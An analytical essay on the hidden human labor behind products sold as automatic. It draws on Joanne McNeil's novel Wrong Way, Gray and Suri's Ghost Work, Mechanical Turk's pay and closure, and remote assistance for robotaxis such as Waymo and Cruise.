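# Joanne McNeil on the hidden human labor behind automation and AI

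## What does Joanne McNeil argue about the people behind automated systems?

Joanne McNeil is an American essayist, journalist and critic who has written mostly about technology for about twenty years. Her first book, *Lurking* (2020), tells the history of the internet from its users' perspective. Her first novel, *Wrong Way* (2023), follows a woman who drives a supposedly driverless car from a hidden compartment. In interviews around the novel's publication, McNeil argued more generally that products companies sell as automatic, and as artificial intelligence in particular, depend on workers the customer never sees.

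Hidden labor here means paid human work that a product needs in order to function and that its users do not see. McNeil more or less believes three claims about it: that people are involved, that somebody conceals their involvement, and that their involvement will last. She tends to argue these as one claim, though they are not always true together. A company can employ people behind a machine and say so in its advertising, or it can hide people whom it will replace in two years.

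### The chess Turk and fauxtomation

In 1770 the Hungarian inventor Wolfgang von Kempelen showed the Habsburg court in Vienna the Turk, a chess-playing machine with a carved figure in Turkish robes seated at a large cabinet. Before a game, the exhibitor would open the cabinet's doors to show the clockwork. A human chess player hidden inside worked the figure's arm. Lincoln Michel writes in *The Paris Review* that the computing pioneer Charles Babbage lost to the Turk twice. Babbage knew it was a trick, but in Michel's account the games still gave him the idea that a machine could think, and he started on his calculating engines soon afterwards.

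Amazon borrowed the name for Amazon Mechanical Turk, its online marketplace where people do very small tasks for piece rates. In Pioneer Works' *The New Mechanical Turks*, an interview with the writer Claire Evans, McNeil calls the marketplace an "incredibly exploitative labor arrangement" and says it interested her that Amazon chose the name "without any sense of irony". The name is also oddly candid about the human labor involved. Businesses that buy work there know that people do it, though those who later use the businesses' products may not.

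In *The Automation Charade* (2018), an essay for the magazine *Logic*, the writer and filmmaker Astra Taylor coined the word "fauxtomation" for passing off human work as the work of a machine. She complains partly that people are incurious about how the services they use every day work, so they believe the hype and fail to see or value the human labor involved. Kelly Pendergrast adds in *Performing Automation* that workers now often keep up this pretense from a distance, as the remote assistants of "self-driving" cars do, which cuts them off still further from customers. McNeil instead puts the worker back inside the machine.

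### What happens in *Wrong Way*

The novel takes place in and around Boston in 2028. Teresa Kelly is 48 and lives with her mother because she cannot afford a place of her own. In the opening chapter, available online as FSG Originals' *Read the First Chapter*, she swims laps at the Y, and each lap's number reminds her of the job she had at that age. At sixteen she sold rings and pendants in a catalog showroom and loved that the store trusted her with the cash and the safe. Those showrooms and their jobs have since disappeared. At eighteen she read sales scripts over the phone in a windowless room. McNeil told Evans that she did much the same work in the fall of 2008, reading scripts off a screen from ten to six, and that an automated system would have been easier for the company. In Los Angeles Public Library's *Interview With Author Joanne McNeil*, she says that people talk about the gig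 economy as almost separate from the rest of working-class labor, and that she included Teresa's work history to show that it isn't.

A recruiter then finds Teresa a contract with AllOver, a technology giant whose app handles search, payments, tickets and its own currency. RealClearBooks' *The False Promise of Driverless Cars* (2023), an extract from McNeil's interview with *Esquire*, quotes part of the pitch, which calls each recruit "a VIP with a backstage pass to a new career". Teresa will work on the CR, a driverless car for the app's best-paying customers. Billboards promise them luxury and privacy. According to The Endless Bookshelf's *Wrong Way by Joanne McNeil* (2023), she notices in the training hangar that every trainee is slim, dark-haired, about five and a half feet tall and "small enough to hide".

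AllOver calls these people "seers". Each one drives the car while lying folded in a compartment that the passengers cannot see. McNeil says in Our Culture's *Author Spotlight* that the car has some self-driving technology, but not enough to be roadworthy without Teresa.

The company reveals this to its recruits through a game. A group of trainees plays chess against robotic ducks, which first display their inner workings, as the Turk's exhibitor displayed those of his machine. When the game ends, the trainees learn that a person was sitting behind a pane of fake cogs. AllOver's managers then tell them that the Turk may have been a hoax, but it inspired real inventions, including the telephone. The recruits therefore learn that they are part of a similar deception and hear it justified at almost the same time.

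They also hear that the job is temporary. The Fiction Addiction's review of *Wrong Way* describes Teresa as a contractor without health insurance, a stopgap until the real self-driving cars arrive. She accepts this. The pay is good enough to put a tiny basement apartment within reach, she likes driving, and she doesn't have to smile at customers, which she hated doing in earlier jobs.

Early on, Teresa glimpses what may be a sexual assault in the back of her car, but the view is blurry and she isn't sure. She tries hard to report it but can barely get a human administrator at AllOver to speak to her. McNeil told Our Culture that she wanted to depict the common experience of sensing that something is wrong while the system around you keeps "running out the clock". Having seen the incident harms Teresa too, and she slowly realizes that this is part of why she wants an answer. By the last pages,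 after another traumatic event, she is repeating the chief executive's slogan and looking forward to her next shift.

Reviewers tended to admire the novel's social observation more than its story. Kirkus Reviews called *Wrong Way* sharply observed and extremely well written but said it "doesn't entirely work as fiction", because readers are more than halfway through before they learn why such an intelligent woman is so passive. The Fiction Addiction's reviewer thought the book was about an idea rather than a character, and could not tell from the ending whether Teresa was alive or whether anyone had found her out. Bekah Waalkes of *The Atlantic*, in a review excerpted on Book Marks, called Teresa's recollections "occasionally heavy-handed". Others were much warmer. The Endless Bookshelf made it book of the year, and the bookshop City Lights quotes Peter C. Baker of *The New Yorker* on its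 "literary sneak attack" on the idea of the future.

The complaint from Kirkus matters for the argument as well as for the book. A novel can show what an arrangement would feel like from inside and why somebody would agree to it, though not how common it is. If Teresa's reasons for agreeing stay obscure for half the book, *Wrong Way* is slow to provide the one kind of evidence a novel is good for. Her long run of lost jobs does eventually explain most of those reasons, so a reader who skips the reminiscences because they seem tedious may be skipping the argument.

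### The argument in five steps

McNeil has not set the argument out formally. Put together from the 2023 interviews, it runs roughly as follows.

1. AI replicates things that people do, so it needs human labor somewhere. McNeil told the Los Angeles Public Library that the failures of the technology "always come back to human labor", which is either in the training data or fills the gaps when the system goes wrong. The support here is an argument about how the technology works, plus one example: *The New York Times* had just reported heavy intervention by remote operators at Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. As a description of most AI products in 2023 this seems right. It is not a law. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in 2017 by playing against itself, with no human games to copy, so a machine can take over a human task without human examples. The two sorts of labor also differ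 a good deal. A remote operator is on shift while the car is moving. Someone whose old web pages ended up in a training set did that work years ago, for other reasons, and nobody at the AI company paid for it. McNeil told Evans that "every single application" relies on an "AI underclass", and that is a much larger claim than the reasoning will carry.

2. Companies hide this labor because the appearance of autonomy sells. HOLO's *Joanne McNeil Reminds Us Driverless Cars Are Not So Driverless* (2023) quotes the nearest thing to a defense of this step, from the *Esquire* interview. McNeil asks whether anyone would feel safer in an autonomous vehicle "knowing how often someone is, in fact, interacting and perhaps intervening", and answers that she would not. That gives companies a motive for keeping quiet, which is some way short of showing that they do. It is also open to doubt as psychology,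 since plenty of passengers might find a human on call reassuring. There are better examples outside the car business. Evans offers the workers who listened to what people said to Siri and Alexa at home. Vora and Atanasoski (2026), in *AI’s AURA*, begin with Tesla's party of October 2024, where humanoid robots served cocktails to the guests; within days it came out that people had been helping to operate them remotely. In both cases the audience had good reason to think it was dealing with a machine.

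3. Companies describe the workers as a stopgap, but the replacement keeps receding. In the novel AllOver makes exactly this promise. In the interview, though, it is Evans who says that human labor stands in for an ideal that never arrives. McNeil replies with a real case, content moderation (the checking and removal of what people post online), and predicts that Facebook and Google will always keep some humans on it. So the step rests on an invented company, an interviewer's reading and a forecast about one occupation. It is also the step most exposed to time. When McNeil began the book in 2018 she assumed that self-driving cars would still be unavailable to the public when she finished, and she told Our Culture that she grew nervous during the final copy edits, as news of Cruise and Waymo came in.

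4. Some customers would rather not see the workers. McNeil's version of this is specific about class. The very rich will keep their chauffeurs, she told Evans, because a chauffeur is a mark of status. The upper middle class will take to driverless cars, because "bearing witness to the working class reminds them of their own uncertain futures". This is an observation by someone who has thought about class for a long time, and she cites no survey of riders to back it. Duller motives would fill the same cars: a lower fare, curiosity, a wish to be spared small talk, a fear of being alone at night with a strange man at the wheel. A survey that asked people why they chose a robotaxi would help less than one might hope, since hardly anybody would tick the box for embarrassment about inequality. But if McNeil is right, the preference ought to be strongest among people who are comfortable and worried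 about staying so, and to weaken among those rich enough not to worry. Somebody could check that.

5. The workers bear the cost. One might expect surveillance here to mean a boss watching the staff. For McNeil the damage comes from doing the watching. Teresa likes being in the shadows, but as McNeil told the Los Angeles Public Library, she is never away from people; she just deals with them one way. McNeil set herself a limit when she invented the job, which was that it should be no worse than gig work that already exists. Her yardstick was moderating Facebook, where contractors on low pay watch beheadings and sexual assaults, in ordinary offices, after trainers have made it all sound normal. She describes the harm to Teresa as slower, a "boiling frog situation". On weak protection the interviews have less to offer. Evans is the one who says that such workers lack it, and the novel agrees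 by giving Teresa a contract and no benefits. The harm to moderators rests on extensive reporting, as McNeil says. That the harm would carry over to someone concealed in a car, or to an operator at a desk pressing buttons when a car gets stuck, is a guess, if a reasonable one.

The first of these steps is the strongest, and the one a robotaxi company could accept without embarrassment. The second and third steps contain nearly all the accusation.

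McNeil says less about remedies. She told Evans that she could not see a company of Meta's size losing its power without government intervention, either antitrust action or regulation strict enough to make targeted advertising basically impossible. She also thought that the political will for this had stalled since she wrote the book. These measures concern Meta's size and its use of personal data. Breaking up AllOver would leave several smaller companies free to hide drivers in their cars, and a ban on targeted advertising would not get Teresa health insurance. A duty to tell passengers who is driving, or a rule about when a contractor counts as an employee, would address hidden labor more directly. McNeil told Our Culture that there are ways to eliminate the moderator's job, but she did not describe them. In the same interview, she said that where public investment is flimsy, companies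 such as Uber and Airbnb step in and people come to depend on them, which seems closer to the novel's concerns.

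## What did Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri find about ghost work?

McNeil invented Teresa's job, but many real people do hidden work behind products that look automatic. Mary Gray, an anthropologist, and Siddharth Suri, a computer scientist, began studying them in 2013 as researchers at Microsoft. In *Ghost Work*, Gray and Suri (2019) use the title phrase to mean on-demand human work, done through software, that makes websites and AI systems appear automatic.

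Gray and Suri give the example of an identity check on an Uber driver. The driver shaves off his beard, so his morning selfie no longer matches the photo on file, and Uber's software suspends his account. Both photos go to CrowdFlower, a company that supplies workers by the task. A woman at a kitchen table in Hyderabad compares the photos while a timer runs and clicks "okay". The driver then picks up his passenger in Chicago, and neither of them learns that she exists. Gray and Suri reconstructed this scene rather than watching it, but they report that about one in every 100 Uber pickups in the United States, roughly 13,000 a day, depended on such a check.

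### How a task passed through Mechanical Turk

Amazon opened Mechanical Turk in 2005 and closed it in September 2026. It called the buyers "requesters" and each microtask a "human intelligence task". A task went through five steps:

1. A requester wrote a program that needed an answer software could not supply, such as whether a photo showed a camelback couch. The program sent the question to Mechanical Turk through an API, a fixed set of commands that lets one program call on another. With it went a price, a time limit and any conditions on who could answer.
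2. Workers searched a long list of tasks. Anyone who met the conditions could accept one, though the good ones might last only seconds.
3. The worker did the task in a web browser and submitted it. Requesters often bought the same answer from several people and went with the majority.
4. The answer returned through the API in the same form as the output of any other program. All the requester saw of the worker was an ID, such as A16HE9ETNPNONN.
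5. The requester approved the work and paid, or rejected it and paid nothing. Amazon Mechanical Turk told workers that it played no part in this decision. If the requester did nothing for 30 days, the work counted as approved.

A rejection also lowered the worker's approval rate, the share of her submitted tasks that requesters had accepted. Many requesters opened their tasks only to workers with high rates. Gray, Ali and colleagues (2016) say in *The Crowd is a Collaborative Network* that even a rate in the low nineties excluded a worker from most tasks.

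Jeff Bezos called Amazon's Mechanical Turk "artificial artificial intelligence", according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026).

### What the work paid

Suppose a new worker spends 20 minutes finding ten tasks and 40 minutes doing them, at 40 cents each. She earns $4.00 an hour, though counting only the time spent on the tasks would give $6.00. If a requester then rejects one task, her pay drops to $3.60 and her approval rate to 90 percent, which may shut her out of better work later.

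Hara, Adams and colleagues (2017), in *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, measured actual earnings with a browser add-on that logged 2,676 workers on 3.8 million tasks between September 2014 and January 2017. The median worker earned about $2 an hour, and only 4 percent earned more than $7.25, the federal minimum wage. The average requester paid more than $11 an hour, but low-paying requesters posted far more tasks. When the team counted unpaid pauses of up to a minute between tasks as working time, the median rate for a stretch of work fell from $3.18 an hour to $1.77.

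The sample was not random, because workers chose whether to install the add-on. Half of them logged about six hours or less, which suggests that many were beginners. The add-on also could not distinguish slow work from breaks taken after accepting a task, although the team discarded the longest and shortest 5 percent of tasks to limit this problem. These flaws could shift the median somewhat, but they seem unlikely to account for the whole gap between $2 and $7.25.

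Gray and Suri are more optimistic about experienced workers, who they say can match the hourly pay of ordinary service jobs. Joan, their American example, doesn't fit this claim well. She works from her mother's house in Houston labeling flagged pictures, and after years of practice she makes roughly $40 in a ten-hour day. Similar money goes much further in India. Kumuda, a mother of two in Chennai, made about $350 a month, more than her husband, and was the highest earner in her town.

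### Who did the work, and why

*Ghost Work* draws on more than 200 interviews and tens of thousands of survey responses from the United States and India, along with dozens of experiments. Gray and Suri compared four platforms: Mechanical Turk; Microsoft's internal equivalent, the Universal Human Relevance System; LeadGenius, a start-up that finds sales contacts for businesses; and Amara, a nonprofit site for captions and translation. Microsoft employed both researchers and owned one of the platforms, which is a reason for some caution, though outsiders would probably have struggled to survey hundreds of workers on an internal Microsoft system.

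Gray and Suri sort the workers into three groups. "Experimentalists" try a task or two and usually leave, "regulars" put in a few hours when they can, and "always-on" workers treat it as a full-time job. Roughly 20 percent of the workers do 80 percent of the work. This makes any statement about the typical worker hard to interpret, including the $2 median, which counts someone who tried the site for an afternoon the same as Joan.

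Workers' motives varied too. In 1,729 surveys, between 46 and 71 percent of workers, depending on the platform, gave money as their main reason. The others named reasons such as learning skills, using free time or being their own boss. People with other sources of income were more likely to give these answers. In interviews, workers talked about fitting tasks around children, avoiding commutes and getting away from hostile workplaces. Lakshya, a mechanical engineer in Delhi, looked for work for at least a year after an accident paralyzed him from the waist down. He turned to Microsoft's platform partly because nobody there would see his disability.

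The same anonymity also harmed workers, because requesters could forget that they were hiring people. Workers had little recourse when a requester rejected good work, and platforms suspended accounts without a clear explanation. Any worker could undercut any other, so pay gradually fell. Many people in India worked through the night to catch tasks that American companies posted during US business hours. Gray and Suri call this thoughtless treatment of people through software "algorithmic cruelty".

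Gray and Suri also write that even the poorest workers saw the job as a choice. Krystal Kauffman disagrees in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (2026). She turned to Mechanical Turk in 2015, when a serious illness forced her to work from home, and it became her full-time job. She says she "had no meaningful choice". The two accounts are closer than they sound, since Gray and Suri concede that people's willingness to put up with ghost work mainly shows how bad the alternatives are. But employers will draw a different lesson if they hear that workers chose the job rather than that they had nowhere else to go.

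### Workers who helped each other

Gray and colleagues interviewed 118 Mechanical Turk workers in India, surveyed 1,364 in India and the United States, and found that workers helped one another. The platform gave them no way to talk to each other, so requesters tended to picture thousands of separate individuals. Workers helped friends open accounts and avoid scams, passed on news of good tasks and reliable requesters, and sometimes did the tasks together. Fareed, who supported his family in Hyderabad through Mechanical Turk, belonged to a circle that rang each other's phones and hung up before the call connected, a free signal that good work had appeared. Others stayed on the phone all night to keep each other awake. One woman suggested that the platform's designers "open an office so that I can meet my co-workers!"

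The researchers posted a 25-cent task asking workers to mark their location on a map and say how they had heard of the task. Of nearly 5,000 responses, 41.3 percent came through online forums and 36 percent through Mechanical Turk's own search. For *The Communication Network Within the Crowd* (2016), Yin, Gray and colleagues then asked workers to name the colleagues they talked to. Of the 10,354 people they reached, nearly everyone active at the time, only 13.4 percent were connected to another worker.

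That second figure is probably too low, because the study counted a link only if one worker had shared a nickname made up for the study with another. The interviews very likely overstated how connected workers were, since the team found some of its subjects through forums and other workers' referrals. Reading a forum also involves much less contact than having a colleague. The safest conclusion is that a minority had real working relationships and a larger group picked up tips from people they didn't know.

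### The paradox of automation's last mile

Gray and Suri call the gap between what a person can do and what a computer can do the "last mile". Gray had already described the paradox of this gap in *The paradox of automation's “last mile”* (2015), a post for the Social Media Collective, a group blog. Engineers want software to do something it cannot yet do, so they pay people to handle the failures and label examples. The software learns from the answers, and those people lose that task. By then somebody has thought of a new use for software, which fails in new ways, and the hiring starts again. For example, few people needed to check millions of strangers' posts for hate speech before social media existed.

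In Gray and Suri's account, automation takes over the work, one task after another. Each job is temporary, but ghost work as a category lasts. In *Wrong Way*, by contrast, the real driverless car keeps failing to arrive.

Gray and Suri write at one point that the desire to eliminate human labor "always generates new tasks for humans", but elsewhere they say only that nobody can be sure the last mile will ever be finished. Their evidence supports the weaker claim. Even if the stronger one were true, the new tasks might be fewer than the old ones, pay less, or go to different people. The total amount of ghost work could shrink even if the paradox held.

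Their explanation is that most real tasks, unlike the board game go, have no fixed rules and no single best answer. But they wrongly say that the go program AlphaGo Zero learned from its predecessor's experience by playing against it. AlphaGo Zero, like DeepMind's AlphaZero, learned only from games against itself.

### The end of Mechanical Turk

Amazon stopped accepting new Mechanical Turk customers on July 30, 2026, and news of the closure broke on August 25. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Closure FAQs* (2026) confirm that the service shut permanently on September 30. The only reason Amazon gave was "an assessment". Kauffman writes that only a fraction of users saw the banner announcing the closure, and that most workers she met heard from each other. Workers were still using the networks that Gray and Suri had described to share news that had not reached them from Amazon.

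Krista Pawloski, an organizer with the workers' group Turkopticon, blamed a long decline as Amazon invested little and rivals such as Scale AI and Prolific drew workers away. The Next Web also cites Swiss researchers who found in 2023 that up to 46 percent of the workers were using AI to do their tasks. The study covered only one task, summarizing medical abstracts, so the figure doesn't apply to surveys or image labeling. Pawloski, who began the work in 2008 while on maternity leave, still said it provided meaningful income and flexible hours. *‘Losing a piece of my life’* (Schlosser, 2026) reports nostalgia as well as anxiety on the forums.

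There seems to be no hourly wage figure for the marketplace's last two years. Press reports mention a few cents a task, and Kauffman says the work was typically underpaid, but neither gives the hours needed to calculate an hourly wage. The $2 median is about ten years old and comes from a marketplace that has since closed, so it should not be used as an estimate of what data workers earn today.

### Two accounts of hidden work

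McNeil calls Mechanical Turk exploitative. Gray and Suri think on-demand work is neither good nor bad in itself, and that it turns into ghost work when companies hide it and nobody sets rules for it. In both accounts, software separates the worker from the person who benefits, but McNeil's also involves deception. Gray and Suri do say that companies often hide workers on purpose, but much of what they found looks more like indifference. When Gray asked requesters what they knew about their workers, one answered, "Why would I want to know that!?" Suri had used on-demand work platforms for years to run experiments and knew little about the people on them.

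McNeil better conveys what it is like to be the person in the compartment, hour after hour. Gray and Suri report how many workers gave money as their main reason for doing the work, and they met people, such as Lakshya, who were drawn to it partly because it made them invisible. Teresa likes being unseen too, but someone who read only the novel might attribute that to her temperament.

Gray and Suri's remedies also address hidden labor more directly than McNeil's do. They want truth in advertising wherever people do the work behind a service, and they want companies to answer for the labor in digital products as they do for the labor in food and clothes. They want employment rules to go beyond the choice between full-time and freelance work.

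### Invisible to whom?

Kumuda was hardly invisible to people in her village. In a 2021 essay for the magazine *Interactions*, the researcher Noopur Raval asked to whom ghost work is invisible, and what happens once somebody sees it. Casilli (2025), in *Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence*, reports Raval's wider objection that the idea of invisible work takes a Western point of view and oversimplifies relations of power.

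One reply is that the term is harmless if it means only that certain people don't see the worker. The woman in Hyderabad is invisible to the Uber passenger, whatever her neighbors know about her. Some workers use this language themselves. Kauffman writes that the people whose labor made automation possible are "the least visible in the system". Williams and Miceli (2023), in *Data Work and its Layers of (In)visibility*, keep the term but argue that exposure alone is "certainly not enough" without better pay, enforceable labor standards and a say in decisions. That seems right, since the Hyderabad woman's pay wouldn't rise just because a passenger learned about her.

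A reviewer for Jotwell, a site about legal scholarship, also notes that Gray and Suri sometimes use "ghost work" for every kind of platform worker, though the phrase better suits the unseen people supporting AI. The broader use inflates the numbers. One estimate they cite, of 1.25 to 2.5 million Americans in on-demand work, starts from Uber drivers, who are visible to their passengers. Antonio Casilli's alternative term, "inconspicuous production", is broader still and includes unpaid users, such as people who pick out traffic lights to prove they are not robots. The term rightly recognizes that such users supply training data, but it puts a few seconds of unpaid clicking in the same category as Joan's ten-hour day.

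Recent scholars mostly accept that AI depends on human work but disagree about why. Nemer and Sobral (2025), in *Artificial intelligence as heteromation*, use "heteromation" for systems that look self-sufficient but need people to function. In a passage that Harvard's Berkman Klein Center reproduces, they say that ghost work does more than fill technological gaps, and that global inequality and stories about automation help sustain it. Better software should replace workers who are there because the software fails, but a company that uses people because they are cheap may keep them long after it could have built a replacement.

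Williams and Miceli give an example where the second explanation looks plausible. Workers in Madagascar watched security footage day and night for "smart" cameras whose sellers credited the results to AI. This is fauxtomation in Taylor's sense, and about as close to Teresa's compartment as any case in the research. Williams and Miceli also cite a survey of 2,830 European "AI" start-ups, 40 percent of which showed no evidence of using AI, as a sign of how common such concealment is. The survey is weak evidence for that, because a start-up that exaggerates its AI may just as easily be running ordinary software as hiding workers.

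## How much human help do robotaxis and delivery robots need?

Robotaxis are the closest real equivalent to Teresa's car in *Wrong Way*, and McNeil went to ride in some before the book came out. *Joanne's day riding Waymo Ones*, an issue of her newsletter, describes a wet New Year's Day she spent hailing Waymo cars in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix. Waymo is the robotaxi company of Google's parent, Alphabet. A person drove her on all four rides she took.

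The app had told her that "an autonomous specialist" was coming along. The first driver sat in silence while an automated voice greeted her by name. When she asked why he was driving, he said the company was short of staff over the holiday and hadn't had time to set up the autonomous system. The second driver suspected the weather was the reason, and said he normally worked remotely. Another told her none of the cars were running autonomously, and whether they would the next day depended on how fast the puddles dried.

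We can't estimate how often Waymo used drivers from four rides on a rainy holiday, and McNeil admits the day was atypical. The app announced the driver, so Waymo didn't exactly hide him, but she objects that nobody explained why he was there and that he seemed to have been told to act as if he weren't.

### Coco's pilots and Waymo's denial

McNeil returned to the subject in *Waymo Money, Waymo Problems* (2025), an essay for the *New York Review of Architecture*. In Echo Park, her neighborhood in Los Angeles, she followed a delivery robot made by Coco Robotics. It headed straight for a young woman, who had to step out of the way. Later it rolled into a tree pit and repeatedly tried to climb out while a small crowd gathered. McNeil felt sorry for it, then realized that her pity was for whoever was steering it from "maybe Finland, maybe the Philippines".

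Coco openly publicizes its remote pilots and looks for recruits who have played video games such as Mario Kart. Zach Rash, a cofounder, told McNeil that if a wheelchair user needs the whole sidewalk, an operator takes over, turns the robot around and finds somewhere for it to wait. The company had just raised $80 million, so its openness evidently hadn't deterred investors. That counts a little against McNeil's view that companies hide workers because the appearance of autonomy sells. Her view fits Tesla's cocktail-serving humanoid robots better.

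McNeil treats Coco as an exception and Waymo as more typical. Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, had said on the podcast *Hard Fork*, "We do not do remote driving. It is all onboard software systems." But earlier that year, in a filing asking the California Public Utilities Commission for permission to extend its service to San Jose, Waymo described staff who "are able to remotely move" its cars if the software fails. The commission approved the expansion in May 2025 and said the human involvement reduced risk. Waymo did not answer McNeil's request for comment.

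### Advice and driving

Whether Mawakana contradicted the filing depends on what counts as remote driving. A remote driver, or teleoperator, directly controls the vehicle's movement, while a remote assistant advises a vehicle whose software keeps control of the driving. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, helped write an industry standard on the difference in 2023. *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares the company's remote assistants to the dispatchers who advise human truckers.

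Waymo's reply to the same inquiry, from Senator Edward Markey, gives the most detail on how a request works:

1. The car's software meets an ambiguous situation and sends a request for help. It may do this even when it could confidently carry on, and it keeps control of the car while it waits.
2. Waymo's system passes the request to a free agent with the right certification. Agents do not sit watching particular cars.
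3. The agent reviews the scene and answers. The task may be as simple as checking whether the car is clean, or it may mean suggesting a path around an obstacle.
4. The software checks the suggestion against current conditions, then follows it, delays it or rejects it. In one video that Waymo has published, the car holds off on a suggested route because a cyclist is about to cross it.
5. The agent goes back into the pool, and the next request may come from any other car.

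All this takes seconds, and according to Waymo the software resolves the large majority of its requests before an agent replies.

Waymo also has a tool that doesn't fit neatly into either category. If a car has stopped in a lane of a fast road, a specially trained agent in the United States can prompt it to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, agents had used the tool only in training. This may well be the remote movement of cars described in the California filing. If so, Mawakana could fairly deny that Waymo practiced remote driving. The phrase "all onboard software systems" is harder to defend, because a listener would not guess from it that people were responding to the car's requests for help.

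### Cruise in 2023

Public figures on how often robotaxis need help are rare. The best known concern Cruise.

In October 2023 a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car. The car stopped, then dragged her 20 feet. According to the California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the state revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused its video of the crash before the dragging. In November 2023 *The New York Times* reported that Cruise's staff intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles, and that the company had about 1.5 operations workers per car. Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, replied that the cars received remote assistance 2 to 4 percent of the time.

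The reply does not contradict the report. A car averaging 10 mph takes half an hour to cover five miles, and 3 percent of half an hour is 54 seconds. Cruise's cars could therefore need help on most trips and still drive themselves nearly all the time. McNeil, speaking to the Los Angeles Public Library, called it "stunning" that a company would put such a vehicle among pedestrians and children after its founder had talked so much about safety. General Motors later stopped funding Cruise, and the taxi service never returned.

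### Seventy agents for 3,000 cars

Waymo published staffing figures in a blog post, *Advice, not control* (February 17, 2026). About 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars that provided over 400,000 rides and drove over four million miles a week. Roughly half of the agents worked in the Philippines, through outside vendors.

That comes to 43 cars per agent, though some of the cars will have been parked or charging. Keeping 70 agents on duty around the clock takes about 706,000 minutes of work a week. Divided by 400,000 rides, that is about 1.8 minutes per ride, or 11 seconds per mile. The time agents spend helping cars must be lower, since the total includes time spent waiting for requests. Waymo's agents take short tasks from a shared queue, which is much closer to ghost work than Teresa's job of driving one car for the whole trip.

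Keeping seventy people on duty all week takes about 290 people working 40 hours each. The figure of seventy also leaves out most of the people who keep the cars running, as Waymo itself pointed out to Markey. These include mechanics, electricians, security guards, drivers who test the technology, and the staff who get cars ready for passengers. Reist (2026), in *Cleaning Up Poop*, interviews a depot worker who has found human feces, and worse, on the back seat. McNeil once moved to the other side of a Waymo to avoid a mud-colored splotch. Drivers usually clean conventional taxis themselves, so some of this is old work that has moved out of the passenger's sight.

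Some of the help comes from people robotaxi companies don't pay. In August 2025, an autonomous vehicle became stranded near a grass fire outside Redwood City, and a California Highway Patrol officer needed about 30 minutes to get into it and move it. *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from Senator Dave Cortese's office, cites this case as a reason for new legislation.

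Averages also don't show when cars need much more help than usual. On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals, and Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The city's dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to have cars moved and waited on hold for 53 minutes on one call. If Waymo had about as many agents on duty then as in February, there were about 23 stops per agent.

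McNeil had argued two months earlier that errant Waymos were a sign of overstretched remote teams, and that if too few workers were covering too many cars there was "no software solution". She was right that the teams were overstretched, at least on the night of the blackout, but her claim about software was too strong. Waymo has since updated its software to deal better with dark traffic signals, which should cut requests for help in the next blackout. But a company that staffs for ordinary days will still be short of people in an emergency its engineers didn't foresee.

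### What the companies told Senator Markey

In February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, sent seven companies 14 questions about their remote workers. His staff published the results in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Every company refused to disclose how often its workers intervene. Waymo called the figures trade secrets but said that requests per mile had fallen. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, argued that the numbers would be misleading because companies measure them differently. That concern is reasonable, but it is a better reason to adopt a common definition than to withhold the numbers.

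The replies were more forthcoming about what remote workers can do. These are five of the seven:

| Company | The most a remote worker can do | Where the workers are |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | Drive the car at up to 10 mph, as a last resort | Texas and California |
| Waymo | Prompt a stopped car to move at 2 mph | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines |
| Zoox | Suggest a path | United States |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve a driving choice | Michigan |
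| Aurora (trucks) | Give information or advice | Texas and Pennsylvania |

Tesla is the only company here that plainly allows remote driving. Tesla says an operator can take over only from a standstill, after everything else has failed, to avoid a wait for someone to collect the car. Markey's staff were right to single out Tesla's silence about how often this happens, because without that figure an outsider can't tell whether remote driving is a rare rescue or a routine part of the service.

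The report is less convincing about delay. The median one-way delay between a Waymo and its agents is 250 milliseconds for those overseas and 150 for those in the United States. The report treats this gap as a serious risk, citing research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote *driving* dangerous. But another tenth of a second makes little difference when an agent takes several seconds to read a scene and answer, and the car is meant to avoid collisions without any help.

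The report's most damaging evidence is a National Transportation Safety Board finding that a Waymo illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. All the companies had given assurances that their software would reject dangerous advice. Markey's office wonders whether the worker lacked an American license or was looking at outdated images, though it has no evidence for either. Software can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist there. But a car requests help when its interpretation of the scene is uncertain, so a simpler problem may be that the software has little to check the answer against.

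### Are remote assistants drivers?

Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who specializes in autonomous vehicle safety, thinks remote assistants are in effect drivers. The school-bus case is a good argument for this view. A worker whose mistake can send a car past a stop sign while children are boarding has some of a driver's power to do harm, whether or not she touches a steering wheel.

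Others find such help unremarkable. The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objects to laws that set the same requirements for remote assistants and remote drivers, because the two jobs differ so much. The companies say they disclosed the practice long ago. Aurora says it has discussed remote assistance publicly since 2019. Waymo published an outline with videos in 2024, and Zoox published a safety report the same year.

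These disclosures weaken McNeil's claim that very few AI companies openly acknowledge their remote workers, and Markey's claim that the public had barely heard of them. They don't refute either claim, since few passengers read safety reports, and a company can describe a practice in full on its blog while an executive dismisses it on a podcast. Koopman's view seems right about responsibility but wrong about the amount of work. Someone who spends at most 11 seconds on each mile is not driving the car in any ordinary sense, but their errors can matter as much as a driver's.

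McNeil expects passengers to feel less safe once they know how often people step in. But Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Nusca (2026), in *What California regulators want from Waymo*, that people accept a technology more readily when they understand its limits, and that companies could earn trust by being open about them. Coco's experience slightly supports Reimer's view, though people have less to fear from a late food delivery than from a car on a freeway.

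### Does Waymo's safety record come from easy routes?

In the October 2025 essay, McNeil called Waymo's accident data "skewed". She wrote that human drivers have to deal with all sorts of obstacles and weather, while Waymo's cars did not yet use freeways and stayed inside districts the company had picked.

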